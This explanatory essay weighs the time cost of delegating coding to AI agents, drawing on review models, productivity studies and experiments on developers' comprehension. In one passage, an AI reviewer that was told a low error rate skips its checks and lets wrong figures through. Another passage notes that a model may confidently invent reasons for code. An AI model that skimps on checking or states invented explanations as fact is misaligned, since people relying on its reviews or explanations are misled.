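In minutes of the developer's time, a delegated task costs:

cost = specification + review + switching + (chance of failure × rework) + (chance of an escaped defect × cost of the defect)

An escaped defect is a fault that passes every check and review and reaches the main version of the code. The agent's running time isn't in the formula because the developer spends that time working on the billing rules. If the developer watched the agent instead, all of its running time would count.

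Suppose writing the three endpoints by hand would take the developer 60 minutes. The table compares two versions of the task, using invented numbers. In the easy version, agent B copies an existing pattern and the developer already has the permission tests. In the hard version, there is no pattern to copy, so the diff takes about twice as long to read, and half the attempts need 40 minutes of rework.

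| Minutes of the developer's time | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 8 | 8 |
| Review | 12 | 25 |
| Switching | 5 | 5 |
| Expected rework | 20% × 40 = 8 | 50% × 40 = 20 |
| **Cost without escaped defects** | **33** | **58** |
| Expected cost of an escaped defect | 3% × 600 = 18 | 3% × 600 = 18 |
| **Full cost** | **51** | **76** |

Before counting escaped defects, delegation saves 27 minutes on the easy version and two on the hard one. With a 3% chance of a defect that takes 600 minutes to deal with, the expected saving on the easy version falls to nine minutes, and the hard version has an expected loss of 16. One defect could take those ten hours if it let customers open one another's invoices, because somebody would have to find the fault, repair it, work out who saw what, and write to the customers.

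The developer might have made the same mistake by hand, so only the defects that delegation adds should count. If 2% of hand-written versions would have contained such a fault, delegation raises the rate by one percentage point, and the time lost is six minutes instead of 18.

Five minutes for switching may be too low. If agent B interrupts the developer's work on the billing rules three times, and getting back into it takes ten minutes each time, switching takes 30 minutes. The easy version then takes 58 minutes even without defects, so interruptions can use up nearly all the time saved.

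The cost of a defect is usually the number a developer knows least about. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, suggests working out the cost at which delegation stops paying:

break-even cost of a defect = minutes saved per task ÷ additional defects per task

If all 3% are additional defects, delegating the easy version saves time as long as a defect takes less than 15 hours to deal with (27 ÷ 0.03 = 900 minutes). For the hard version, the limit is 67 minutes, and a serious permissions fault will nearly always take longer than that.

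### Reviewing faster and missing more

A developer can always save time by reviewing less, but will then miss more faults. Lijo models review as a search in which the chance of missing a fault after V minutes of reading is e^(−V/k), where k is the average time it takes to find one.

Suppose k is five minutes and 20% of agent B's results are faulty. A developer who reads each result for 12 minutes misses 9% of the faults, so 1.8% of all results enter the main version with a fault. A developer who reads for six minutes misses 30%, so 6.0% do. The shorter review saves six minutes per task but lets through 4.2 more faults per 100 tasks. If each fault takes up 600 minutes, that adds about 25 minutes per task.

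The model also gives the best length for a review:

best review time = k × ln(fault rate ÷ threshold), where threshold = k ÷ (cost of a defect − cost of rework)

Here the threshold is 5 ÷ (600 − 40), or 0.9%, and the best review takes about 16 minutes. If a better agent halves the fault rate to 10%, the best review takes about 12 minutes, and 0.9% of results still contain an undetected fault. So for a developer who reviews for the best length of time, a better agent shortens the review but doesn't make the merged code safer, until the agent's fault rate falls below the threshold and checking takes more time than it saves. The model assumes that longer reading eventually finds any fault, which is doubtful for omissions such as agent B's missing ownership check.

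A developer who trusts the agent too much will look faster than one who doesn't. Lijo tested the effect of misplaced trust on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs written by another model. In one set, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true rate, no wrong figure got through. When the prompt put the rate at 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Under the time values set in the prompt, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of damage. People may respond differently, but a developer who has merged ten good results from an agent could easily underestimate its error rate and check too little.

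Agents may also leave behind the errors that are easiest to miss. Galiani, López and Sosa (2026) found in *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* that using an agent instead of a chatbot removed almost all the failures in which a script didn't run or returned incomplete results, but only about half of those in which the script ran and returned a wrong value.

### OpenAI's version of the formula

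OpenAI published a simpler calculation for professional work in general. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, compared AI models with experts on tasks from 44 occupations. They then estimated how long an expert would need to try the model once, review its work, and redo the task if the work wasn't good enough:

time = model's running time + review + (1 − win rate) × time by hand

The average task took a professional 404 minutes by hand. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, and reviewing its work took another 109. Graders preferred GPT-5's work to a professional's on 39% of tasks, which is its win rate. If a professional redoes the other 61% by hand, the average time per task is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The whole process is then 1.12 times as fast as a professional working alone, compared with 90 times if nobody checks GPT-5's work.

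| Model | Win rate | Speed-up without review | With review, one try | With review, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-4o was the fastest of the four and would have slowed the expert down, because so much of its work needed redoing.

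All four models are now old, and current ones would win far more often. But as Lijo points out, unless review got faster, even a perfect and instant model could make this process only 3.7 times as fast (404 ÷ 109). For the easy version of the endpoints, the limit is 2.4 times (60 ÷ 25).

The formula omits the time spent writing instructions and switching between tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it also omits the damage from catastrophic mistakes. But it overstates the time delegation takes in another way, because it assumes a full redo whenever the professional's version was better. Other experts who reviewed GPT-5's losing work most often judged it acceptable but weaker. A developer who finds two poor annotations in agent A's diff asks for a correction instead of starting again.

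### METR's attempts to measure the saving

The best-known experiment is METR's trial from early 2025, in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in their own projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

This result comes from much weaker tools than today's, and it is an average. Lijo reanalysed the data and found them consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. Distraction may explain some of the time lost in ordinary work. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls looking at social media while a prompt ran and staying there long after it finished, though less so during the trial.

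METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they consider its results unreliable. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out a slowdown.

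The true saving was probably larger, because the trial missed many of the people and tasks that AI helped most. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

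Some developers also couldn't say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while the agent ran. Suppose the developer spends five minutes on agent A's specification at 10:00, writes billing rules until 10:45, and reviews the annotations until 11:00. The annotations took an hour by the clock but only 20 minutes of attention. If the developer reports the hour, the experiment's results will leave out the whole benefit of working on something else.

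METR analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work in each transcript. METR divided this by the time the person had spent with the agent, counting every ten-minute period in which they typed at least one message. Each period counted once, even if they used several sessions during it. The ratios for individual staff members ranged from about 1.5 to 13.

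The person with the highest ratio ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Running more agents may have saved time, but it may also have produced more work that nobody needed. It is hard to tell with only seven people.

METR calls these ratios a soft upper bound on the real gain, for several reasons. The AI model usually gave longer estimates than people did, and METR had only 34 human estimates for comparison. The transcripts contain only tasks that people chose to give an agent. Someone who works four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings gets 2.5 times as much done overall. Some of the work also wouldn't have happened without AI, including about three and a half of the eight pull requests in one person's sample, or 47% of that sample's estimated time.

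The method of counting time probably also misses some supervision. If a developer spends 25 minutes reading a diff on GitHub without typing anything to the agent, those minutes don't count. When developers delegate several tasks in parallel, this kind of review could take more of their time than any other part of the work.

People's own estimates are also high. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of how much more valuable AI made their work was lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. METR staff, who knew how wrong developers' estimates had been in the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group.

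The most recent result comes from METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November. Participants had eight hours of active human time to speed up a program that trains a model, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Active human time is the right measure for delegation, and the result suggests that savings are growing as models improve. But nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so it can't show how much time either model saved. The task was also easy to check, because timing a program shows whether it runs faster, while checking who may read an invoice is much harder.

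### More code, but not much more finished work

If review takes up some of the time saved, data on whole companies should show it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from 718 firms that track their engineers' work with Jellyfish software. The firms adopted AI tools at different times between 2021 and early 2026, so the researchers could compare changes at firms that had adopted them with changes at firms that hadn't yet.

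After firms adopted coding agents, their engineers added 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. Reviews took longer, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments. Completed work rose slightly, but not statistically significantly, whether Chen and Stratton counted resolved issues or whole projects. Their estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%, but not a modest gain. They also found no sign that each issue had become a bigger job, which would have hidden an increase.

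In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They distinguish synchronous agents, which the developer watches, from asynchronous agents, which the developer leaves to run, as in parallel delegation. They matched each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people used AI.

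In the paper, autocomplete raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by about 40%. Adding synchronous agents brought the total increase to about 140%, and adding asynchronous agents brought it to 180%. Asynchronous agents therefore added about a sixth to the commits of people who already used the other tools. Synchronous agents increased lines of code by 741% and pull requests by 65%, but increased releases, the versions published for others to use, by only 20%.

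With all three kinds of tool, commits increased by 180%, but the number of projects a developer worked on increased by only 50% and releases by 30%.

To explain the shrinkage, Demirer, Musolff and Yang model software production as a series of stages. At each stage, people combine the output of the previous one with further work, such as review. If the human work stays the same and the previous stage produces A times as much as before, the next stage's output grows by this factor:

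growth = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here θ measures how strongly a stage depends on the previous stage's output, and σ measures how easily more of that output can replace human work. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3 and code is a poor substitute for review. If θ is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited amount would raise it by only 26%.

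The amount of code is therefore a poor measure of time saved. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI speeds up nothing else, a standard economic model gives a gain of 8^0.5, or 2.8 times. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated a gain of about 2.5 times, which could fall to around two after allowing for wordier AI code. Others at METR disagreed with the assumptions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) can't settle the matter publicly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

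### Other explanations for the gap

Neither the study of firms nor the study of GitHub assigned AI tools at random. A firm might buy coding agents just as it starts rewriting its main product, then produce much more code and finish fewer issues because of the rewrite. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing of adoption depended largely on security checks, legal approval and pilot schemes, which take longer at some firms for reasons unrelated to growth. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that adopters and their matches followed similar trends before adoption and, as a check, repeated the analysis on coding tools that don't use AI. This makes such a coincidence less likely but doesn't rule it out.

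Longer reviews don't necessarily mean that agents write worse code. If a firm starts requiring a second approval for AI-written changes when it adopts agents, reviews will take longer however good the code is. Reviewers may also become stricter even if the rules stay the same, as many respondents to Rahman and colleagues' survey said they were. A firm that relaxes its rules would see faster reviews and perhaps more escaped defects, though the LeadDev survey suggests that few firms would notice the defects.

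Developers may also spend the time they save on jobs that matter less. In METR's (2026) example, an engineer splits an eight-hour day evenly between documents and pull requests, and each document or pull request takes an hour. If AI halves the time for a pull request, the original four documents and four pull requests take six hours, a gain of 33% (8 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.33). If the engineer instead fills the day with four documents and eight pull requests, the gain looks like 50%, because that work would have taken 12 hours without AI. Under METR's assumptions, the gain in value lies between the two.

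The gap can be much wider when a task takes almost no effort with AI. If an agent builds a chart of past invoices that nobody asked for, it may save two days of work that the developer would never have done. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks". The research group Epoch AI likewise treats its own estimates of engineers' effort as an upper bound on time saved, because people without AI would build less or build something different. Agent A's annotations and agent B's endpoints already needed to be done, so this objection applies less to them.

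The developer may also save time by shifting work to a colleague. Suppose the developer skips the 12-minute review of the easy version and asks a colleague to do it. The colleague doesn't know the specification and needs 25 minutes. The developer's time falls from 33 minutes to 21, but the team's total rises to 46. Scientific American describes engineers helping co-workers with incomplete AI-made software and open-source maintainers losing time to poor AI submissions. A study that times only the person who delegates will miss this extra work. Chen and Stratton's measures of completed work include its effect because they cover the whole firm.

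So agents probably speed up writing code, but review limits how much of that code becomes finished work. Delegating agent A's annotations doesn't necessarily lose time, though. The studies average over all kinds of tasks, many of them harder to check, and neither measures how long developers worked. Some developers may have used the time they saved to test more carefully or stop work earlier.

### Why many small handovers can cost more than one larger one

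Each handover needs instructions, a review and a switch of attention, so dividing work into smaller pieces can make it take longer. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* with a theory in which a job consists of steps in a fixed order. When AI does several consecutive steps, they form a chain, and a person checks only the result of the last one. Adding a step to the chain therefore requires no extra checking, but it makes the chain more likely to fail.

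Agent A's cycle of annotating and type checking is this kind of chain, because the developer reads only the final diff. Inspecting the code after each step could take the developer longer than writing the annotations.

Delegating a step can make sense even when the developer would do it better. The developer might write one of agent B's error messages faster than the agent could, but doing so halfway through would mean stopping the session, reading the unfinished code, and restarting the agent.

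The theory fits code less well in one respect, because a longer diff takes longer to review. The table therefore gives the same total review time for three endpoints whether they come from one session or three. If one endpoint is faulty, the developer spends 40 minutes reworking all three with one session, and about 13 minutes reworking only the faulty one with three.

| Minutes of the developer's time | One session | Three sessions |
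|---|---|---|
| Specification | 8 | 12 |
| Review | 12 | 12 |
| Switching | 5 | 15 |
| Expected rework if each endpoint has a 10% chance of failure | 11 | 4 |
| **Total** | **36** | **43** |
| Expected rework if each has a 30% chance of failure | 26 | 12 |
| **Total** | **51** | **51** |

When the agent's work is reliable, handing over all three endpoints in one session takes less time than handing them over separately. At a 30% failure rate, the two take about the same time. The comparison somewhat overstates the time for the single session, because a developer who finds one faulty endpoint can usually leave the other two alone. But reviewing the three separate results in one sitting would avoid most of the extra switching.

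Demirer, Horton and colleagues found some support for the theory in data on many occupations. People hand a smaller share of a job to AI when the steps suited to AI are scattered through it than when those steps come one after another. An AI model supplied the order of the steps, so the evidence is fairly indirect, and it isn't specific to programming.

Giving agent B all three endpoints of the billing project at once makes sense because they share a pattern, a specification and a set of tests. Adding the invoice record to the same session would save another handover. But if the agent chose the wrong format for an amount, the mistake would affect all three endpoints and any billing rules the developer had written in the meantime.

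## What happens to the developer's understanding of the code?

Developers tend to understand and remember code less well when an AI wrote it than when they wrote it themselves. In short experiments, the difference was modest for a single function and large for a small website. Nobody seems to have measured the difference after several months, when it would probably matter most.

To write a function, a developer has to decide what it should do in each case, run it, and find out why it fails. They remember some of those decisions and failures. A reviewer sees only the finished version and can approve it without considering any alternative. A developer who doesn't remember what the code assumes can't easily specify a change to it or judge the result. In *Comprehension Debt*, Osmani (2026) gives that name to the growing gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it anyone understands.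 Others call it cognitive debt.

### An endpoint that fails seven months later

Suppose agent B's endpoints have been in use for seven months when the company starts allowing two owners per account. A second owner tries to open invoice 5012 and gets "not found". The developer checks the database and finds the invoice there.

The cause is agent B's ownership check, which compares the user only with the account's first owner. Anyone who fails the check gets "not found", because the developer didn't want strangers to learn which invoice numbers exist. A developer who had written the check would probably suspect it quickly, but one who read it once, seven months ago, might spend an hour looking for a fault in the database query.

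A bad repair is a greater risk than the delay. The developer might tell an agent, "Owners get 'not found' for invoices that exist. Fix this." The agent could fix it by letting every member of an account read that account's invoices. A developer who has forgotten that ordinary members shouldn't see them might approve the diff. The tests for each role and action would catch this mistake, but the developer wouldn't learn from them why the rule exists.

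### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about people who supervise automated industrial processes. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails, but the operator's skills fade without practice. An operator who suddenly takes over also has to work out the current state of the process, which someone controlling it by hand would already know. Because the failures left to people are often the unusual ones, the operator may need more skill than before. Bainbridge also warned that later operators of automated plants would lack the experience of the first ones, who had learned by doing the work manually.

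Later researchers called this the out-of-the-loop problem. In a 1995 experiment, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people do a navigation task with an automated adviser, which then failed. People with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to decide what to do, and how much of that grasp they lost depended on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause was the shift from working things out to passively receiving answers.

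The billing developer is only partly out of the loop. Writing the billing rules keeps their general programming and debugging skills in use, and they know `calculate_invoice` well. But they get no practice with the web framework's permissions, where a fault in agent B's work could do the most damage. Unlike a pilot, a developer can often restore an earlier version of the program and then read the code without hurrying.

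Bainbridge's warning about successors applies more to junior developers, because beginners learn by doing tasks that suit an agent, such as scaffolding endpoints and fixing small bugs.

### The experiment on learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study run through an Anthropic research programme, tested whether AI help reduces learning. It recruited 52 developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. A randomly chosen half could use an AI chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks and then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

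Anthropic reports average quiz scores of 50% with AI and 67% without, though the paper's difference of 4.15 points out of 27 is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The gap was largest on debugging questions. The typical participant without AI had run into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI, and so had more practice at finding out what was wrong. The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the other group in about 25, which was not a significant difference.

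Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant:

| Style of use | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
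| Repeatedly had AI fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The groups are tiny, and people chose their own style, so those in the top rows may have been more curious. Still, the table suggests that having AI write the code needn't prevent learning if the developer then tries to understand it. Shen told Scientific American that the aim should be to use AI to deepen cognitive effort, not to avoid it.

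The study covered about an hour of learning with a chat assistant. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because using them requires even less of the user, but they didn't test that. The result is also weak evidence about whether experienced developers lose skills they already have.

Evidence from outside ordinary software work is similar but also mixed. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help did worse once that help was removed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for competitive programming. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite programming contests. Perhaps the strongest programmers use AI alongside practice rather than as a replacement for it.

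### How well people understand code they have just produced

In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues had 54 computer science students build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Half used an agent that edited their code. The other half used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so those students had to write or adapt the code themselves. All the students then answered questions about their code without looking at it, except for excerpts in some questions.

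The agent users built better games but understood their code much less well. They were worse at recognising what their code contained and explaining what parts of it were for, but no worse at predicting what a change would do.

Next, everyone had 20 minutes to add features such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. The agent users did about as well as the others, because their better starting code roughly made up for their weaker understanding of it. The students generally preferred the agent, despite rating their own understanding lower.

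*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports a test of how well people could find bugs in code they had written by hand, code they had built with a chatbot, and code they had never seen. The 35 participants ranged from students to professional developers. Each had three small Java tasks, one of which was an invoice calculator. They wrote one function by hand and another with the chatbot, and only read the description of the third. The researchers then planted four or five bugs in each function and asked the participants to find them without AI.

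| | Written by hand | Built with a chatbot | Never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Share of found bugs that people put down to memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |
| Average time to write the function | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |

The chatbot saved people ten minutes of writing and added only 30 seconds to their search for bugs, but they missed 20% of the bugs in the code they had built with it, compared with 11.5% in the code they had written by hand. Each piece of code was a single function, and people searched it in the same session they produced it. A developer who reviews agent B's diff had less part in producing it than the chatbot users had in producing their code, so the developer's understanding probably falls between the second and third columns.

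Oertel and colleagues also summarise two smaller studies. In one, with 15 people, GitHub Copilot improved performance on an existing program without improving understanding, although people who checked their work often understood more. The other, with 21 people, found no major overall difference in understanding with and without AI, but developers who let the AI direct the work did well only while they had access to it.

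### Debugging and maintenance at work

Evidence from companies is weaker. The research firm Coleman Parkes surveyed companies for Undo, and InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports the main finding, that coding agents have sped up code generation but moved the main bottleneck to debugging, understanding and maintaining code. Undo sells debugging tools, so it benefits if customers see debugging as the bottleneck. The finding fits the experiments, but a survey of opinions can't show that lost understanding caused the shift. More code would mean more debugging even if developers understood all of it.

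*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich et al., 2026) reviewed 76 sources, mostly articles by practitioners. Developers described code that worked and passed its tests, but they discovered that nobody could explain it when somebody had to change it. One wrote that a ten-minute repair can become a four-hour investigation when nobody understands the system. These accounts show how the problem can arise, but not how often it does. People with strong opinions about AI are also more likely to write such articles.

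### Why the loss may not matter

Developers have always relied on code they didn't write. The billing developer has probably never read most of the web framework, and understands little of how the database works internally. Undo was founded in 2005, and Deslandes (2026) describes its speciality in *AI ate the easy bugs. Undo’s CTO isn’t worried* as costly bugs in code whose authors left long ago. Tavantzis and colleagues agree that the problem is old, but argue that AI has increased its scale and speed.

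The comparison with a framework is only partly accurate. A popular framework has documentation, maintainers, and thousands of other users who find its faults. Agent B's endpoints have none of these unless the company provides them.

A developer can also ask an agent to explain the code. Given the error report for invoice 5012, a current agent would probably find the ownership check within minutes, so the developer wouldn't need to remember where it was. But the code doesn't record why the developer wanted "not found", or whether ordinary members should be able to read invoices. One practitioner in the review warns that a model may make up a reason and state it confidently. The real reason might be in the old session log, if somebody kept it.

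The experiments don't settle this disagreement, because they tested people without AI or with only limited help. They show that unaided understanding falls, but they don't test the reply that developers no longer need as much of it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a related gap in the evidence. Controlled studies can measure learning but not on a large scale, and the large records of AI use don't show what people learned.

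A better test would randomly assign developers real tasks to either code by hand or delegate to an agent, then ask the same people to fix a fault in that code six months later with any AI tools they like. A third group could fix code that a colleague had written by hand, as developers have always had to do. If all three groups made correct fixes equally quickly, the loss of understanding would hardly matter. If the people who had delegated approved more wrong fixes, explanations on demand would not be enough to make up for that loss.

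### Ways to keep the understanding

Practitioners recommend several remedies, but most of the evidence for them is indirect.

Developers can keep the design decisions for themselves, for example by writing the function names, types and interfaces by hand and letting the agent fill in the rest, as the review suggests. In Balepur and colleagues' study, agent users who translated the requirements into technical instructions averaged 74% on the comprehension questions, compared with 65% for those who pasted the requirements in. The two groups scored similarly on a test of background knowledge. Oertel and colleagues likewise found that people who copied less of the task description into their prompts, and less of the chatbot's code into their solutions, later located bugs faster. Neither study assigned people to these habits, so the habits may not have caused the better understanding.

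Written decision records preserve reasons that the code doesn't contain. For the invoice endpoints, the record could be short:

> Requests for missing and forbidden invoices should both get a "not found" reply, so that nobody can learn which invoice numbers exist. Only billing staff and the account's owner may read an invoice. This assumes one owner per account.

The last sentence would have shown where the fault was, and the one before it would have been a warning against the bad repair. An agent working on the code later can read the record too. Tavantzis and colleagues call for research on whether such records help people understand and change AI-written code. A record becomes useless if nobody updates it when the rule changes.

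Another remedy is to have the developer explain a change before merging it. Some practitioners have an agent quiz them and block the change until they can answer. In Shen and Tamkin's study, two people did something similar by having AI write the code and then asking questions about it. This style of use had the highest average quiz score. But reading an explanation may not be enough. In Balepur and colleagues' study, the six students who asked the agent to explain the project averaged only 64% on the comprehension questions. Retyping the code, which some practitioners also recommend, has less support. Shen and Tamkin found no notable difference in quiz scores between people who typed out the AI's code and people who pasted it.

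After reading agent B's diff, the developer could close the file and try to explain where the program decides who may read an invoice and what that check assumes about owners. If they can't, they should read that part again before merging.

Finally, a company can name one person who is responsible for each merge. One practitioner in the review suggests that at least one person should fully understand every AI-generated change before it goes live. No study in the review or among these experiments tests whether naming someone reduces faults, but it does give colleagues somebody to ask and that person a reason to read the code carefully. The named person still may not fully understand the code. In the LeadDev survey, most respondents said they understood the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail. When the responsible person leaves, a successor has to learn the code before taking over,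 and the decision record is a good place to start.
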